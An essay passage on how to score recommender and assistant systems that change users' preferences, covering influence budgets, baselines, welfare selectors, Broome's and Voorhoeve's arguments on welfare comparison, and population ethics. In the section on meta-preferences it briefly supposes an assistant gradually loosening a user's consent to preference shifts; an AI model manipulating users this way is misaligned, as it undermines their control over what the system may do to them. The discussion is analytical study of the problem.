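$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Delta(t)\le B,\qquad \Delta(t)\le\delta_{\max}\ \text{ for all } t.$$

Suppose a viewer's taste for documentaries, on a scale from 0 to 100, would stay at 50 under the baseline. If a video service raises it to 60 and keeps it there for twenty weeks, the service uses up 200 of its budget. If the service raises it to 60 only in the last of those weeks, it uses up 10. It is reasonable to count a lasting change more heavily, but a change made just before the designers stop measuring uses up very little of the budget, even if it lasts for the rest of her life.

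As written, the formula limits how far she can be from the baseline at any time, although the paper presents $\delta_{\max}$ as a limit on the speed of change. If $\delta_{\max}$ is 10, the service may never take her past 60, however slowly it goes, but it may move her from 40 to 60 in one week. To limit speed, designers would have to cap how far her taste moves each week, compared with the baseline.

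$\Delta$ can also be zero when a person's taste changes a lot, because it compares averages. If a service has an even chance of pushing her taste to 0 or to 100, her expected taste stays at 50 and $\Delta$ is zero, even though she is certain to end up at an extreme. Designers could detect such changes by comparing whole distributions, as Carroll and colleagues' constrained objective does.

Even so, a limit on preference change can make the choice between scores less important. With the 100 users of types H and E, system S won on the existing-user score, but system T won on the resulting-population score, 800 to 600, because it converted 50 people. If the designers can keep T to 5 converts, those converts still raise its resulting-population score, but only to 575, so S wins on both scores.

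This agreement still depends partly on the scale for E's welfare. If we add a constant $k$ to E's utilities, T's lead on the resulting-population score with 5 converts is $5k-25$, so T wins only if $k$ is above 5. With 50 converts, it won whenever $k$ was above −4. Even with the budget, we don't know how well off an E is compared with an H, but the designers would have to misjudge this by more before the error changed their decision.

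These proposals also need a goal for the system to pursue within the limits. *Constructive Alignment* proposes an estimate of the person's true well-being over time, which includes both satisfied preferences and objective flourishing. People who disagree about what well-being is would also disagree about this estimate, but a strict limit on how much the system may change preferences would reduce the harm from a wrong one.

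### What the baseline decides

The paper doesn't prescribe a single baseline. It suggests minimal intervention for some systems, but for an educational system it suggests comparing the effect on a pupil with that of a human tutor. It also concedes that a no-intervention baseline isn't good enough where people's preferences are already developing in harmful ways, for example because of addiction or discrimination.

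Suppose a man's urge to gamble is 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. Advertising will raise it to 80 within a year if nobody intervenes, while a good therapist would lower it to 20. One assistant doesn't intervene, so his urge rises to 80. Another persuades him to resist, and his urge falls to 40. The designers require his urge to be within 25 points of a reference level at the end of the year.

| Baseline | Urge to gamble after a year | Distance for the assistant that leaves him at 80 | Distance for the assistant that brings him to 40 |
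|---|---|---|---|
| He stays as he is now | 50 | 30 (fails) | 10 (passes) |
| Nobody intervenes | 80 | 0 (passes) | 40 (fails) |
| He sees a good therapist | 20 | 60 (fails) | 20 (passes) |

The formula and the limit are the same in every row, so which assistant the designers may use depends only on the baseline. If they choose the user's present condition, they give special authority to the preferences he has at deployment, as the existing-user score does. If they choose the no-intervention baseline, they give that authority to the preferences he would have developed without the assistant. The therapist is a good baseline only if we already think he would be better off with a weaker urge to gamble, which is the kind of judgement that goes into a type score.

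So choosing a baseline for a limit on influence implicitly settles part of how to score the system, but not all of it. Two designers who disagree about whether later satisfaction counts could both accept the no-intervention baseline for a film recommender, because neither trusts the company to change people's tastes. They can agree on that without agreeing on what makes a life go well. They would need to agree on more to choose a baseline for an assistant that people use to fight an addiction.

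Doing nothing can also be hard to define. A news feed has to show something, and whatever it shows will have some effect. Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the inactive option in their clickbait example, and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. In the 2022 recommender study, even a feed that chose content at random shifted people's tastes.

Competition makes the no-intervention baseline weaker still. Suppose ten companies run similar chatbots, and each compares its users with what they would have been like without its product. Most of those users would have used one of the other nine chatbots instead. If all ten push people's politics in the same direction, each company will find that it has almost no influence, even though together they have a great deal. A regulator could compare users with people who don't use chatbots at all, but in a few years such people may be rare and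 unlike most users in other ways.

### Choosing which preferences count in each context

An institution could announce in advance which of people's preferences count, instead of measuring how far people have changed. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, arrives at this idea from welfare economics. The field's second fundamental theorem states that, under certain conditions, a market can reach any efficient outcome if the government first redistributes wealth. The theorem assumes that each participant has stable preferences, but Perrier considers advanced AI agents whose choices fit different preferences in different contexts and can't all be explained by a single set.

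For the standard proof to work with such agents, each needs what Perrier calls a "welfare selector":

$$\sigma_i:C\to\Theta_i.$$

For every context $c$ in $C$, the selector $\sigma_i(c)$ picks the one set of agent $i$'s preferences that counts there. The selector may depend only on features of the context that the public can verify. It must also be stable, meaning that moving between relevant contexts doesn't change which affordable options the agent prefers to what they get under the plan.

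Perrier requires a selector only for AI agents, but the idea extends to human users. When Alice orders food, her assistant could follow the preferences she had when she set up her health plan, and when she picks a film, it could follow her current ones. Because a news feed and a fitness app are different contexts, a selector could also distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, which none of the eight objectives could do from the numbers alone.

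The selector can do so only because somebody has decided which preferences take priority. Within any one context, it works like privileged reward, with a chosen set of preferences overruling the rest. Perrier says that institutions have to specify the selector and that nobody can infer it from market prices. The advantage over letting a company choose privately is that people can see the rule, argue about it and check whether the company follows it.

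Requiring that the public can verify the context rules out a standard like "go by what she wants when she is thinking clearly", because a company could claim that its users were thinking clearly whenever they wanted to keep watching. But companies can influence verifiable contexts too. If the rules for wellness apps allowed more influence than the rules for entertainment, many companies would soon present their video apps as wellness apps.

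Perrier's definition of manipulation covers people. One agent manipulates another if it changes how she forms her preferences, the change makes her prefer some affordable option to what the plan gives her, and nobody has anticipated, priced, compensated or regulated the change. Perrier calls a change benign if it comes from her own "admissible learning" or from public information, or if it leaves her with no affordable option that she would rather have.

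This last clause counts many changes as benign. An advertisement that makes a woman long for a yacht she could never afford qualifies, because it doesn't affect what she will buy. Zinke's preference adjustment machine, which makes everyone want exactly what they have, qualifies too. Perrier means only that such changes don't upset the economic plan, and the definition is fine for that purpose, but it doesn't protect the person whose preferences change. The other clause doesn't settle much either, because it depends on which kinds of learning are admissible, and Franklin and colleagues leave that open.

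### Whether a system can shape meta-preferences

If people's own meta-preferences set the limits, a system might get around them by changing the meta-preferences. Franklin and colleagues don't offer evidence that AI systems do this, but their account gives reason to expect that they could. A meta-preference is itself a liking or disliking, so habits and surroundings should shape it as they shape other preferences. Someone who has followed an assistant's suggestions every day for a year may well have come to like being guided.

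*Constructive Alignment* calls five constraints on the system "meta-preferences". One is bounded influence. Another is that people should endorse what has happened to them in retrospect, which the paper judges by the preferences they have at the end. Bob the conspiracy theorist would enthusiastically endorse his transformation, so this constraint doesn't protect natural Bob.

The other constraints may still protect him. One of them forbids a system from making people's factual errors worse, which conspiracy theories usually do. Alice is harder to protect, because she can know all the facts about fast food and still have stopped minding. Her protection depends almost entirely on the influence budget and its baseline.

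Designers could ask people for permission before each change instead of approval afterwards, but using the system may also make people willing to permit larger changes. Suppose a user lets her assistant shift her tastes by up to 5 points a month, and working with it makes her a little more relaxed about such shifts. If she raises the limit by a tenth each month, she will be allowing about 16 points a month after a year and about 49 after two. She agreed to every step, but she might have refused if the assistant had asked for 49 points at the start.

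To prevent this, the designers could keep using the meta-preferences she had at deployment. This applies the existing-user score to her views about change instead of her views about films, and it has the same drawback. A man who signs up at twenty wanting nobody ever to challenge his opinions may have changed his mind by thirty, and his assistant should be able to take that into account.

Or they could allow her meta-preferences to change only in ways she approves of, which means consulting her preferences about her meta-preferences. Franklin and colleagues mention that people have some preferences at this level, such as a wish for their ethics to be consistent. But most of us have few settled views at this level, so a system that asked for them would often be helping us make up an answer.

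A simpler rule would let an assistant help someone change what she eats or watches, but not try to change what she allows it to do. Designers can partly follow this rule, for instance by having someone outside the company ask for her permission and by not rewarding the assistant when she agrees. They can't follow it completely, because an assistant that talks to her every day will affect how much she trusts it, and therefore what she allows.

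## Whether welfare can be compared across preference types

In the case of the 100 users, a constant that could not be inferred from any record of their choices determined which system the resulting-population score favoured. Better data about people's preferences would not have helped. Broome explained why in 1993, when he criticised economists for treating a cause of someone's preferences as one of the things she has preferences about.

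### Causes and objects of preference

Suppose a woman cares about comfort $c$ and excitement $e$, and gives more weight to comfort as she ages. If $t$ is her age, this function represents her preferences:

$$U(c,e;t)=\frac{t}{100}\log c+\Big(1-\frac{t}{100}\Big)\log e.$$

Comfort and excitement are the objects of her preferences, because she ranks different amounts of them. Age is a cause of her preferences, because it determines how she ranks those amounts. If she has 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement, her utility is 3.81 at age 30 and 3.97 at age 70, so she seems to gain from getting older.

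But we can multiply the function by $100/t$:

$$V(c,e;t)=\log c+\Big(\frac{100}{t}-1\Big)\log e.$$

At any given age, this multiplies the utility of every option by the same positive number, so she ranks all the options, and all the gambles between them, as she did before. Yet her utility now falls from 12.70 at age 30 to 5.68 at age 70.

Broome's general rule is that two functions represent the same preferences, with the same causes, if and only if

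$$V(x;\phi)=f\big(U(x;\phi),\phi\big),$$

where $x$ stands for the objects, $\phi$ for the causes, and $f$ increases in its first argument. We can stretch or shift the scale differently for each value of $\phi$, as long as we keep the order of the options at that value. A higher number for one option than for another, with $\phi$ held fixed, means that she prefers it. A higher number for the same option at a different $\phi$ means nothing, because another function that fits her equally well may give a lower one. She may have strong views about getting older, but neither function contains them.

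The mistake is easier to make when a cause of someone's preferences is also something she wants. Suppose comfort is addictive, so the weight she gives it depends on $c_h$, the comfort she actually has, instead of on her age. She could lead a life with 70 units of comfort and 40 of excitement, or one with 40 of comfort and 60 of excitement. The table gives each life's value under both functions, with $c_h$ in place of $t$.

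| Comfort she actually has | (70, 40) by U | (40, 60) by U | (70, 40) by V | (40, 60) by V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 4.08 | 3.81 | 5.83 | 5.44 |
| 40 | 3.91 | 3.93 | 9.78 | 9.83 |

The two functions agree in each row, and in each row she prefers the life she is already leading. To find out which life is better overall, one might let each life be judged by the woman who leads it. Mathematically, this means replacing $c_h$ with $c$, which turns $U$ into

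$$W(c,e)=\frac{c}{100}\log c+\Big(1-\frac{c}{100}\Big)\log e$$

and $V$ into

$$W'(c,e)=\log c+\Big(\frac{100}{c}-1\Big)\log e.$$

The comfortable life scores higher under $W$ (4.08 to 3.93), but the exciting one scores higher under $W'$ (9.83 to 5.83). Both functions come from the same preferences with the same causes, so there is no more reason to think that one measures how well off she is than that the other does. Broome thinks there is no good reason to think either does.

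The resulting-population score is a merged function of this kind because it compares numbers from different preferences as if they were on one scale.

Yaari's model of whisky addiction contains the same mistake. Yaari gave the drinker a separate utility function for each time and assumed that one pattern of consumption is better for her than another if it raises at least one of these functions and lowers none. Broome points out that the earlier whisky enters the later function as a cause, and that the drinker may have no preference about how much she drank yesterday.

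We could divide her function for tomorrow, $w_1w_2+b_2$, by today's whisky, $w_1$, because it is a cause of her preferences, but not by tomorrow's whisky, $w_2$, because it is an object of them. If she drinks one unit today, then tomorrow she is indifferent between 2 units of whisky with 10 of bread and 4 of whisky with 8 of bread, since both come to 12. Dividing by $w_2$ would give the two options different values, 6 and 3.

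A company makes Yaari's assumption if it counts any rise in this month's satisfaction as a gain for its users, even though last month's recommendations caused part of the rise by changing their tastes.

### Preferences about being someone else

Some economists hoped to compare different people's welfare using extended preferences, which rank combinations of life circumstances and personal characteristics, including tastes and values. Someone might prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus, for example. Even one person's extended preferences rank the lives of different people, so if everyone had the same ones, we could use them as a common scale.

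Kenneth Arrow thought that everyone would have the same utility function if we counted the ability to enjoy a good, such as wine, as a good itself. Serge-Christophe Kolm reasoned that whenever two people's preferences differ, something must cause the difference. He thought that if we included that cause in the description of what they are choosing between, their remaining preferences must be identical. Harsanyi's causal argument is the most detailed version of this idea.

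Broome's first reply is that a cause is still a cause after it is moved into the description. In Harsanyi's function, the same factors must appear twice, once as features of the lives a person is thinking about and again as the influences that made her who she is. This is why the academic and the financial adviser in Broome's example would still disagree, even if each imagined having had the other's upbringing. We could avoid this duplication by judging each life by the values of the person who leads it, but that step gave us $W$ and $W'$.

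Broome finds a second argument mixed in with the first. If Olga took on all of Neil's characteristics, nothing of her own personality would remain, so living Neil's life would be exactly as good for her as it is for Neil. The same is true of anyone else, so whether being Neil is better than being, say, Petra has the same answer for everyone. If people prefer what is better for them, they must all have the same preference between the two.

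Broome accepts everything except the last step, which we could defend in two ways. The first is to say that a life is better for someone because she prefers it. But then Olga's preference for being Neil over being Petra would make Neil better off than Petra, which it can't do. The second is to say that well-being and preference are distinct, but that people tend to prefer what is good for them. This is true at most of people who are rational and well informed, as Arrow and Harsanyi acknowledged. Broome doubts that even these people would agree in their preferences. An academic who values knowledge and an adviser who values an opulent life may both be rational and well informed, and he doubts that either is objectively wrong. Lives contain different sorts of goods, and he thinks no objective scale ranks every amount of one against every amount of another.

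Broome (1998), in *Extended preferences*, is sure that we can compare the welfare of different people, but says that such comparisons "must be based on something other than preferences". He uses this to argue against ordinalism, the view that we can learn about people's well-being only from their preferences. He reasons that if ordinalism rules out comparisons that we can plainly make, it is false.

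Some comparisons of welfare between people are clear. A man who gives five dollars towards mosquito nets loses far less than a child gains from protection against malaria. Greaves and Lederman (2016) use this example in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, and they consider it implausible for a theory of well-being to deny such facts. They add that almost any sensible way of evaluating large public policies relies on such comparisons.

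### Paul the artist and Paul the banker

A person can tell us which of her possible selves she would rather be, but her answer may change along with her preferences. In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve shows that when it does, asking her does not make welfare comparisons within one life easier.

He distinguishes limited preferences, which rank situations while a person's preference type stays fixed, from extended preferences, which also rank the types she might have. Two gourmands might enjoy the same dishes equally, though only one would gladly trade his taste for fine food for a taste in music. A restaurant app could record their orders for years without detecting this difference, because orders reveal only limited preferences.

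Voorhoeve thinks a preference-based measure of welfare should use extended preferences, because people care about which preferences they have. Being committed to an art or a friend partly means wanting to keep caring about that art or friend. Someone who ranked her possible preferences only by how easily she could satisfy them would lack the attitudes that commitment requires.

Voorhoeve's example is Paul, who has an artist's preferences and could become a banker with a banker's preferences. Voorhoeve assigns 1 to the combination of situation and preferences that Paul now considers best, being a successful artist who loves art, and 0 to the one he considers worst, being a struggling artist with a banker's preferences. Paul rates being a struggling artist who loves art at 0.8, meaning he is indifferent between that life and a gamble with an 80% chance of the best combination and a 20% chance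 of the worst. He rates being a successful banker with a banker's preferences at 0.3, but if he became that banker, he would rate the same life at 1, the best possible.

Suppose first that we measure Paul's welfare in each life by the extended preferences he has in that life. Becoming a banker then raises his welfare from 0.8 to 1, even though Paul the artist thinks it would be a disaster. Helping him remain an artist counts for less than helping him become a banker. This measure leaves out his interest in shaping his own future preferences.

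Suppose instead that we judge both lives by the preferences he has now, as an artist. Going into banking then lowers his welfare to 0.3. But if he becomes a banker anyway, and somebody later offers to turn him back into an artist, we would have to say that accepting would improve his life, because we would still be judging him by values he no longer holds. As a banker, he would think it would ruin his life.

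Averaging the two views has the faults of both. Suppose Paul spends thirty years with an artist's preferences and then ten with a banker's, and we weight the two views by time. His life as a successful banker then scores 0.475, while going back to being a struggling artist would score at least 0.6, even if he rates that life at 0 as a banker. This implies that, after ten years in banking, he would benefit from a change he sees no good in.

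Voorhoeve assumes that nobody has coerced Paul or undermined his ability to think. Either might discredit the banker's view of his life, and we could then reasonably stick with the artist's view. So even a fully effective ban on manipulation would leave designers with this dilemma whenever a system changed people by acceptable means.

The dilemma arises only if extended preferences change. Voorhoeve describes a hedonist who ranks all her possible lives by how much pleasure they contain. If her favourite food changes from fish to steak, we can still compare fish dinners before the change with steak dinners after it, because she would use pleasure to compare them at either time. Many of the changes a recommender causes may be like this. If a man moves from jazz to folk music, and never cared which he liked so long as he enjoyed it, the change creates no new problem of comparison for the designers.

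Broome's argument adds a further difficulty, because the artist's 0.8 and the banker's 1 come from different utility functions. We can compare them only because Voorhoeve's method gives both functions the same maximum and minimum, which Paul's preferences don't require.

### Attempts to rescue extended preferences

Philosophers have raised the even more basic worry that extended preferences may not make sense. Olga can't be Neil, so it's unclear what it would mean for her to prefer being Neil.

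Greaves and Lederman think this worry can be answered. They borrow a case from the philosopher John Perry, who notices in a supermarket that somebody is spilling sugar. He straightens the sack in his trolley only when he realises that he is making the mess. He has learned something about his own place in the world, and we need to make sense of such beliefs whatever we think about welfare. Preferences can also concern one's own place in the world. Greaves and Lederman represent each option as a pair consisting of a possible world and a person in it, and an extended preference ranks these pairs. Olga can rank the pair with Neil in it even though she knows she will never be Neil, just as a sick man can prefer to be well when he knows he won't recover.

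This defence covers only the coherence of extended preferences. Greaves and Lederman go on to reject the attempt to base welfare comparisons on them.

Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, is more hopeful. He begins with two criticisms of Harsanyi, who had asked an observer to imagine being in other people's positions. Some people have characteristics that the observer couldn't acquire without becoming somebody else, so she can't fully imagine having them. She may also prefer a life for reasons unrelated to well-being, such as preferring to be an exhausted aid worker because the work is admirable. Adler replaces empathy with sympathy. His observer ranks lives out of concern for the people who lead them, and relies partly on her own judgements about well-being. He doesn't expect all observers to agree, and he allows for pairs of lives that nobody can rank.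 Adler (2011), in *Harsanyi 2.0*, had already claimed that a repaired version of Harsanyi's account would give comparisons good enough for evaluating social policy.

Greaves and Lederman object that when Adler's observer compares the lives of two different people, she is really forming a belief that one of them is better off. A belief about well-being can't be what makes somebody better off. The objection is serious for anyone who wants to base all comparisons on preferences. It matters less to a designer who only wants a sensible estimate, since careful and sympathetic judges may provide a good one. But the estimate then depends on what the judges believe about well-being, which is the kind of basis Broome said we would need.

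If observers disagree, somebody also has to combine their rankings. Adler has advocated a cautious rule, on which one life is at least as good as another only if every observer ranks it at least as high. Any observer can therefore block a comparison. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, point out that if even one person regards education as a curse, we can no longer say that a life with more education is better than an otherwise similar life with less, or even equally good. In any sizeable country, almost every pair of lives would become impossible to compare.

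They prove that this problem is hard to avoid. Suppose that a rule for combining extended preferences meets four conditions:

- If everyone strictly prefers one life to another, it counts as better.
- If a first life is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third.
- How two lives compare depends only on how people rank those two.
- The rule treats people alike.

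Then, if people's rational preferences about a set of lives could vary widely enough, no life in that set counts as better than another if even one person prefers the other.

Greaves and Lederman advise defenders of extended preferences to give up the third condition. They suggest starting from the Kemeny–Young rule, which chooses the overall ranking that reverses as few of the individual rankings of pairs as possible. This rule would probably allow many more comparisons. But it gives only an order, and a score that adds up welfare also requires a measure of how much better one life is than another. They recommend looking for a version that works with utilities.

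Another problem for any such rule is that its result can change when the system changes people's preferences. With only two lives to compare, the Kemeny–Young rule amounts to a majority vote. Suppose that 70 of 100 people would rather be documentary fans and 30 would rather be fans of short clips. The documentary fan's life then counts as better. If a video service turns 50 of the 70 into clip fans, and they come to prefer being clip fans, the clip fan's life counts as better by 80 votes to 20. The designers would have to decide whether to hold the vote before or after deployment, which is Voorhoeve's dilemma applied to a group.

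### The trilemma

Greaves and Lederman's main objection would apply even if somebody found a good rule. It is a trilemma, and each way out of it has a serious drawback.

The first option is to take people's extended preferences much as they are, apart from correcting factual mistakes and inconsistencies. Olga might then think so little of a banker's values that, if she had to be Neil, she would want those values frustrated. Her ranking of Neil's possible lives would conflict with Neil's own. Disagreements like this can produce contradictions. Suppose that Olga and Neil could each live on the coast or inland, and each prefers the coast for themselves. Suppose also that everybody, including the two of them, would rather be Olga inland than Neil on the coast, and would rather be Neil inland than Olga on the coast. If we respect each person's preferences about their own life as well as everybody's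 unanimous preferences, we get a circle:

Olga on the coast is better off than Olga inland, Olga inland is better off than Neil on the coast, Neil on the coast is better off than Neil inland, and Neil inland is better off than Olga on the coast.

To avoid the circle, we would have to overrule either people's preferences about their own lives or a unanimous preference. Greaves and Lederman think doing either would be too damaging to a preference-satisfaction theory.

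The second option is to require that a rational and fully informed person never prefer a life that is worse. Olga would then have to defer to Neil about which of Neil's lives is better. But if two rational people can disagree about whether it is better to be Olga or Neil, the requirement implies that neither life is better and that the two aren't equally good. Since people could disagree in this way about nearly any two lives led by different people, hardly any such lives could be compared.

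The third option is to require rational preferences to match the facts about well-being exactly. All rational people then agree on which lives are better, so welfare can be compared between them again. But this makes the theory circular, because one life is better than another if rational people prefer it, and people are rational only if they prefer the better life. It also makes one person's rational preferences depend on who else exists. Robert would be fully rational only if his preferences matched the ones Sarah would have if she were rational too, so his rational preferences might have been different if she had never been born.

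If extended preferences had worked, they would also have helped with changes within a single life. Greaves and Lederman mention in a note that one could divide a person into "preference-slices", one for each set of preferences she has during her life, and compare the slices as if they were different people. The artist and the banker would be two slices of Paul. Since extended preferences don't let us compare different people, they don't let us compare the slices either.

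They close with two other ways of saving the preference-satisfaction theory. One is to use the structure of each person's own preferences, for instance by giving everybody 0 for their worst option and 1 for their best. But Kate may care much more about flavours of ice cream than John does, and if flavours are the only options, the rule gives the difference between best and worst the same weight for both of them. The answer can also depend on options that nobody wants. If the designers with 100 users rescaled utilities this way, T would win on the resulting-population score by 80 to 70. If they then added a third system that gives H users 5 and E users 0, S would beat T by 90 to 80, although no user of either type would pick the new system. We could prevent this by including every conceivable option, but it isn't clear what counts as conceivable.

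The other way is to treat the strength of a desire as a basic fact that we can compare between people. We say, for example, that one child wants an extra scoop more than another does. Greaves and Lederman think this approach deserves more work. If it succeeded, we could use preferences to compare welfare, but a system could then raise its score by giving people very strong desires for things they already have.

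### Comparing lives without preferences

Voorhoeve proposes measuring welfare with a list of goods that people with different values can all recognise as important. The list includes developing one's abilities, leading the life one wants with family and friends, job satisfaction and success in one's main projects. It also includes more specific goods such as health, leisure and wealth. Because of what happens to Paul, the list should also include whatever enables people to keep or develop the tastes, values and aims they want to have.

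The same list of goods, with the same weights, applies to everyone, so we can compare Paul's welfare as an artist with his welfare as a banker, or either with a stranger's. Some of the goods are broad enough to fit very different lives. For example, success in one's main projects might mean an exhibition for the artist and a promotion for the banker.

The usual objection to a common list is that it doesn't fully respect each person's own view of her good. Voorhoeve replies that a measure based on preferences doesn't either, once her extended preferences can change. A list that many points of view can accept may be as close as we can get. The reply works well against someone who claims preference satisfaction is neutral. But it doesn't settle how to weight the items on the list, and Broome's doubts about a complete scale suggest that no set of weights is uniquely correct.

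Voorhoeve's list can still decide cases in which one life is better in most respects and not much worse in any. Suppose a video service moves people from documentaries to short clips. The list doesn't rank the videos themselves, but if the people who now prefer clips also sleep badly, see less of their friends and wish they could stop, they are worse off in several respects, and worse off overall under any plausible weights. This comparison is about how people's lives go once they have the taste for clips, whereas a type score would rate the taste itself.

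Hedonists also have a common measure. Either measure would let us say whether a conversion made somebody better off, but it would imply that a person could be right about her own preferences and wrong about how well off she is.

### What follows for the three scores

The existing-user score is the least affected, because every option is scored by preferences people already have. Extended preferences can even improve it. An H user's score of 4 under system T ignores whether she minds becoming an E user, but she can answer that question now, by her current preferences. If each of the 50 converts would rate being converted at 1, T's total falls from 550 to 400. If they would rate it at 7, the total rises to 700, above S's 600. None of this requires comparing the welfare of different types, so extended preferences are useful here even though they fail as a common scale for everybody.

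This score still has two problems. The designers must set an exchange rate between preference types, unless they switch to Song and colleagues' uplift test, which would leave many pairs of systems unranked. The score also measures Paul the banker by the values of Paul the artist.

Adler's approach could sometimes compare levels precisely enough for the resulting-population score. T beats S on this score whenever the constant added to E's utilities is above −4, so if sympathetic observers agreed on an exchange rate but put the constant anywhere from −2 to 3, they would all choose T. An observer who put it at −6 would choose S, and the cautious rule would then give no verdict. In practice, the designers would need judgements about pleasure, health or other goods to fix the constant at all. They would then be using those judgements to measure how well the resulting population is doing, and satisfaction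 would matter only as far as the judgements included it.

Broome's doubts about a complete scale apply to the type score, though his argument about causes doesn't, because the score's ratings aren't meant to represent anybody's preferences. If an academic's and a financial adviser's values are both reasonable, a designer might rate them equally, say 5 each. An adviser who is slightly more generous than usual would then get 5.1, and the score would favour a system that turned academics into advisers of this kind. Most people would find that strange. They would say that the extra generosity makes the adviser's values a little better without making them better than the academic's, and a score that gives each type a single number can't represent that.

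## Broome's argument against treating added people as neutral

The existing-user score ignores everyone born after deployment. If a system stays in use for fifty years, they could be most of the people it affects. But many of us feel that adding a person to the world is in itself neither good nor bad. If that is right, the score seems to leave out nothing that matters, and designers could look after existing users and ignore the people who replace them.

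Broome calls this feeling the intuition of neutrality. He shares it but argues that we have to give it up. His book *Weighing Lives* (2004) gives the full argument, and *Should We Value Population?* (Broome 2005) gives a shorter version. He assumes only that a person's life as a whole can be more or less good. He leaves open what makes it so, and he doesn't equate welfare with preference satisfaction. His argument is about people, with examples such as road safety and climate change, and not about AI or preference change, so any application to preference types goes beyond what he wrote.

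### Making happy people

When a government makes its roads safer, some of the people it saves go on to have children and grandchildren. Broome points out that the combined wellbeing of all these descendants will generally be far greater than that of the people saved. Yet economists who put a value on road safety routinely leave the descendants out. The philosopher Jan Narveson summed up this attitude in 1973: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people".

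Broome doesn't think a shortage of resources can explain this. Each new person leaves less for everyone else, but existing people use resources too. If the loss to others outweighed the good in a new person's life, it would on average outweigh the good in ours. We would then be happy to be rid of people, but in fact we work hard to keep them alive.

Broome interprets the intuition as a claim about outcomes: a world with an extra person is neither better nor worse than an otherwise identical world without her. Her effects on her parents and everyone else still count. The intuition doesn't cover every possible life. We think it is bad to add someone whose life is full of suffering, and some of us think it is good to add someone whose life is wonderful. We feel neutral about the wide range of lives in between, which he calls the neutral range.

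Effects on population also last. A few extra births today lead to extra people in every later generation, because nothing in human demography seems to return the population to the size it would otherwise have been. If millions of people came to prefer a companion chatbot to dating, the chatbot could have a lasting effect on population, and its designers would want to know whether they may ignore this effect.

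### Adding a third person

World A contains two people, each with a lifetime welfare of 5. Worlds B, C and D each contain those two people and the same third person.

| World | First person | Second person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | – |
| B | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Suppose that welfare levels 3 and 6 are both in the neutral range, and that this means adding the third person at either level leaves the world exactly as good as it was. Then A is as good as B and as good as C, so B and C must be equally good. But C is better than B, because it is better for the third person and the same for everyone else. So if neutrality means equal goodness, at most one level of welfare can be neutral, which contradicts the intuition that many are.

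A defender of the intuition can instead make the weaker claim that A and B are incommensurate, meaning that neither is better but they are not equally good. The classic example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between looking after his mother and leaving to fight for France. The two options may be too different to compare precisely. If A is incommensurate with both B and C, the contradiction disappears, because two things can both be incommensurate with a third even though one is better than the other.

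### Greedy neutrality

Broome replies with a case like D, which has the same three people as B. The first person is worse off by 1 in D, but the third is better off by 3, and the worst-off person in D has more than the worst-off person in B. Most people will agree that D is better than B, whether or not they are utilitarians. B is not worse than A, because it only adds somebody in the neutral range. So D is not worse than A either. If it were, A would be better than D and D better than B, which would make B worse than A.

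But between A and D, one person loses 1 and another comes into existence at a neutral level. A bad change and a neutral one should together be bad, yet here the neutral addition cancels the loss. This is why Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy".

It can cancel gains too. In a further world, the first person rises to 6 and the third person has 3. C is better than this world, for the same reason that D is better than B, and C is not better than A. So the new world isn't better than A, although somebody who already existed has gained and the newcomer has a life that nobody objects to. Thomas (2016), in *Topics in Population Ethics*, describes the general difficulty of stating the principle of neutrality without making it so strong that we are neutral about too many things.

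If the number of added people is large, neutrality can cancel very large losses. Broome expects global warming to kill hundreds of thousands of people a year for as far ahead as we can see. It will also change the size of the population, through migration and because the people it kills will not have the children they would have had. If that change is neutral in the greedy way, it will probably cancel the harm of the deaths, and we would have to conclude that global warming is not bad. The same would go for taxes, schools and anything else that influences how many people are born, which Broome thinks is absurd.

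The existing-user score requires a neutrality that isn't greedy. It leaves out the third person, so A beats D by 10 to 9. A designer who defends that ranking by saying that added people are neutral has to mean that they make no difference to the comparison. But if there is a neutral range, the third person does make a difference, because A is then no longer better than D.

### A single neutral level

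Broome concludes that there is only one neutral level. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, sets out the resulting theory from *Weighing Lives*. If $w_i$ is the lifetime welfare of person $i$ and $\nu$ is the neutral level, the value of a world is

$$V=\sum_i (w_i-\nu).$$

Each person above the neutral level makes the world better by the amount they are above it, and each person below it makes the world worse. The table applies this formula to the four worlds.

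| Neutral level | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 10 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 7 | −4 | −8 | −5 | −6 |

C is better than B in every row, as it should be. But D is better than A only if the neutral level is below 5.

The neutral level can differ from the point at which a life stops being worth living, as Bossert, Cato and Kamaga stress in *The structure of critical sets*. Suppose a life at 0 is neither good nor bad for the person who leads it, and the neutral level is 3. Adding 100 people at 2, whose lives are worth living, then makes the world worse by 100. Adding ten people at −5, whose lives are miserable, makes it worse by only 80. So it would be better to add the ten miserable people, which philosophers call the sadistic conclusion. Bykvist (2007) thinks the name is deserved if the neutral level is that of a fairly good life.

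Setting the neutral level at 0 avoids this, but leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. A million people at 90 total 90 million, while a hundred million people at 1 total 100 million. The formula therefore ranks a huge population whose lives are barely worth living above a smaller one whose lives are excellent.

Broome answers that the neutral level is vague. Just as no exact number of hairs separates bald people from the rest, no exact level of welfare separates lives that improve the world from lives that don't. If the level could be anywhere from 0 to 3, it is indeterminate whether the ten miserable people are the better addition, so Broome doesn't have to say that they are. Rabinowicz replies that even this may seem implausible, since most of us think they are definitely the worse addition.

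Designers could avoid choosing a neutral level by scoring average welfare, which many companies already track, but an average can count adding people with good lives as a loss. If existing users are at 6, adding people at 5 lowers the average, even if nobody else is affected. The Uehiro Centre's *How Important Is Population Ethics?* describes a worse problem. If ten people live in agony at −10 and we add ten more at −9, the average rises to −9.5, so creating ten people who wish they had never been born counts as an improvement.

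Discounting future welfare is another possible way to avoid the problem. At 3% a year, welfare 200 years from now counts for less than a three-hundredth of welfare today, so distant population effects hardly matter. Broome objects that discounting would make the killing of thousands in Caesar's Gallic Wars far worse than the killing of millions in the Second World War. We could discount only from the present onwards, but then our values would change as time passes. An act could be right today even though we know that, by our later values, we ought to undo it. Wei Dai's AI has much the same problem, since it does best by freezing its list of people before the list changes.

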